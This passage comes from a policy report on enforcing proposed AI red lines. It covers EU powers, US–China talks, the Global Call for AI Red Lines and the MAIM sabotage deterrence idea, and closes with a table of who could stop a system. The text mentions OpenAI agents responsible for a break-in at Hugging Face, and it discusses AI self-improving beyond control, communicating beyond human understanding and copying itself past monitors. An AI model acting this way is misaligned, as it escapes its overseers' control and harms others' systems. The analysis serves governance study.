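These powers apply to models that companies put on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. They would probably not cover a model that OpenAI or Anthropic used only to build its successor in the United States, the case where Schmidt's first line matters most. A recall would also leave the model running outside Europe. Military systems are exempt, so the Commission has little authority to enforce his line on weapons.

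The Commission has less to lose from a shutdown than Washington does, because the leading developers are American and Chinese. European businesses that depend on a model would still suffer, and the US government might treat a recall as a trade dispute.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). They then agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one calls the subject "SI" and the Chinese one "AI".

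In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for the US and China to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Schmidt's no-surprise rule requires more than an incident channel, because each country would have to give notice before it trained something new. An incident channel works only after somebody notices that something has gone wrong. In July, Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Washington might have had nothing to tell Beijing for a week.

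Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced the next day that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Officials have described only one, which concerns weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent told CNBC both leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version is much weaker because a drone that picks its own target may be making a military decision without launching a major operation.

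Neither government put the agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with people. The agreement extends the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons to a much wider range of decisions, but it has no definitions, inspections or consequences for violations. As described so far, it doesn't require anyone to switch off an AI system.

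### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong means of enforcing them, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed the appeal, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced during the UN General Assembly in September 2025.

The organisers left the choice of lines to governments but suggested examples. One was a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, which covers two of Schmidt's four lines. Another was a ban on developing any system that people couldn't immediately shut down after losing control of it. This second ban would apply before a system is built, whereas Schmidt would let developers build one and unplug it when control fails.

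Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026, and nothing suggests that they will by the end of the month, though several officials have asked for one. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines in September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Countries could meet his timeline and still miss the Global Call's deadline by almost eleven months.

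The closest thing to a result is A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. It is backed by 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia. They want companies to test models before deployment, and they ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as reported in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

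That would be a kind of red line, but crossing it would trigger a meeting. The call is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France aren't among the signatories. Most of the governments with the greatest power over frontier developers have therefore not signed.

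### Sabotage as an off switch

If no government will stop its own companies, a rival government might try to do it for them. Schmidt developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that is supposed to keep nuclear powers from attacking each other. It works like this:

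1. A country makes what they call an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", for example by automating AI research to reach superintelligence first.
2. Its rivals see two ways to lose. The country might succeed and dominate them, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
3. The rivals find out about the project through spying.
4. They sabotage it, perhaps starting with hidden tampering in a training run, then attacking the data centre's power or cooling, and bombing it if nothing else works.
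5. Each country expects this response and so doesn't make the bid.

Schmidt's TED example describes the same steps from the perspective of the country that is behind. That country moves from theft to tampering and finally considers bombing the leader's data centre. Schmidt said people in nuclear-armed countries were already discussing such scenarios.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this standoff largely exists already, because big AI projects are easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, the paper proposes that countries make clear which actions would bring which response, build data centres away from cities, and eventually allow inspections so that nobody strikes by mistake.

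A numerical example shows why mistakes are likely. Suppose a government rates the harm of being dominated at 100 units, thinks sabotage has a 60% chance of working, and expects 30 units of harm from retaliation for a bombing. Bombing is worthwhile only if the government is more than 50% sure that its rival is about to succeed, because 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30. If it expects only 3 units of harm from hidden tampering, the threshold for tampering is 5%. A government that tampered as soon as its estimate reached 5% would be wrong about 19 times in 20, even if its estimates were accurate.

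The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals cannot easily tell how close a project is to superintelligence. They can count chips and photograph data centres, but these are poor guides to progress, and a breakthrough in algorithms may not show up in either. OpenAI and Anthropic struggle to measure how far AI is speeding up their own research, and a foreign spy would have to judge this with less information.

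In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that large AI projects are hard to keep secret from a determined intelligence service. They added that deterrence doesn't need perfect information, because a country may hold back if its rival *might* find out. This is reasonable for a project with thousands of employees and several enormous buildings. It is less convincing about timing, since a spy could know all about a project and still not know whether its staff had recently lost control of the AI.

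Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that sabotage might also fail to stop the project, because developers can spread their computing across many places. Engineers also keep copies of a model's weights. An attack might therefore delay the project by a few months and persuade its government to continue in secret. Tampering with the training could also make the model harder to control, which would bring about the danger the rivals were trying to prevent.

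The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is an act of war, and its government wouldn't know whether more attacks would follow. *Superintelligence Strategy* replies that most sabotage would fall far short of bombing, and that agreeing on a ladder of responses beforehand makes the worst steps less likely. It also argues that the alternatives are worse, since a race without deterrence ends with one country dominating the others or with nobody in control. But agreeing on a ladder takes some trust, and two governments with that much trust might do better to agree on when to stop their own systems.

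MAIM fills a gap in Schmidt's red lines by giving someone outside the company, a hostile government, a strong motive to act. But that government would respond to a rival getting too far ahead, whether or not the rival's system was under control. A country that kept perfect control of a very powerful model could be the first target. Trump said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". If Beijing believes him, it has the motive for sabotage that MAIM describes.

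### Each line and its enforcers

The last column of the table covers duties to stop a system, and leaves out duties to report an incident or pay a fine.

| Schmidt's line | Who would see a system cross it | Who could order a stop | Must anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement beyond control | the developer's researchers, if they still understand the work; perhaps outside assessors | the developer; the European Commission, once the model is on sale in Europe | no law requires it; OpenAI promises to halt further development at its Critical level until it has adequate safeguards |
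| Communication people can't follow | the developer's monitoring staff, for its own agents | the developer; for agents with several owners, each owner separately | no, unless it sets off one of OpenAI's most serious security alerts |
| Direct access to weapons | military engineers and commanders; foreign governments probably wouldn't | commanders, defence ministries and heads of government | no; US policy requires the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system, and the Trump–Xi understanding is unwritten |
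| Copying itself without permission | the developer, if its monitors work; afterwards, whoever owns the computers the copies reach | the developer before the copies leave; afterwards, each computer's owner | OpenAI's staff are expected to pause an attempt they can't rule out within 30 minutes; no one has a general duty to remove copies that have escaped |
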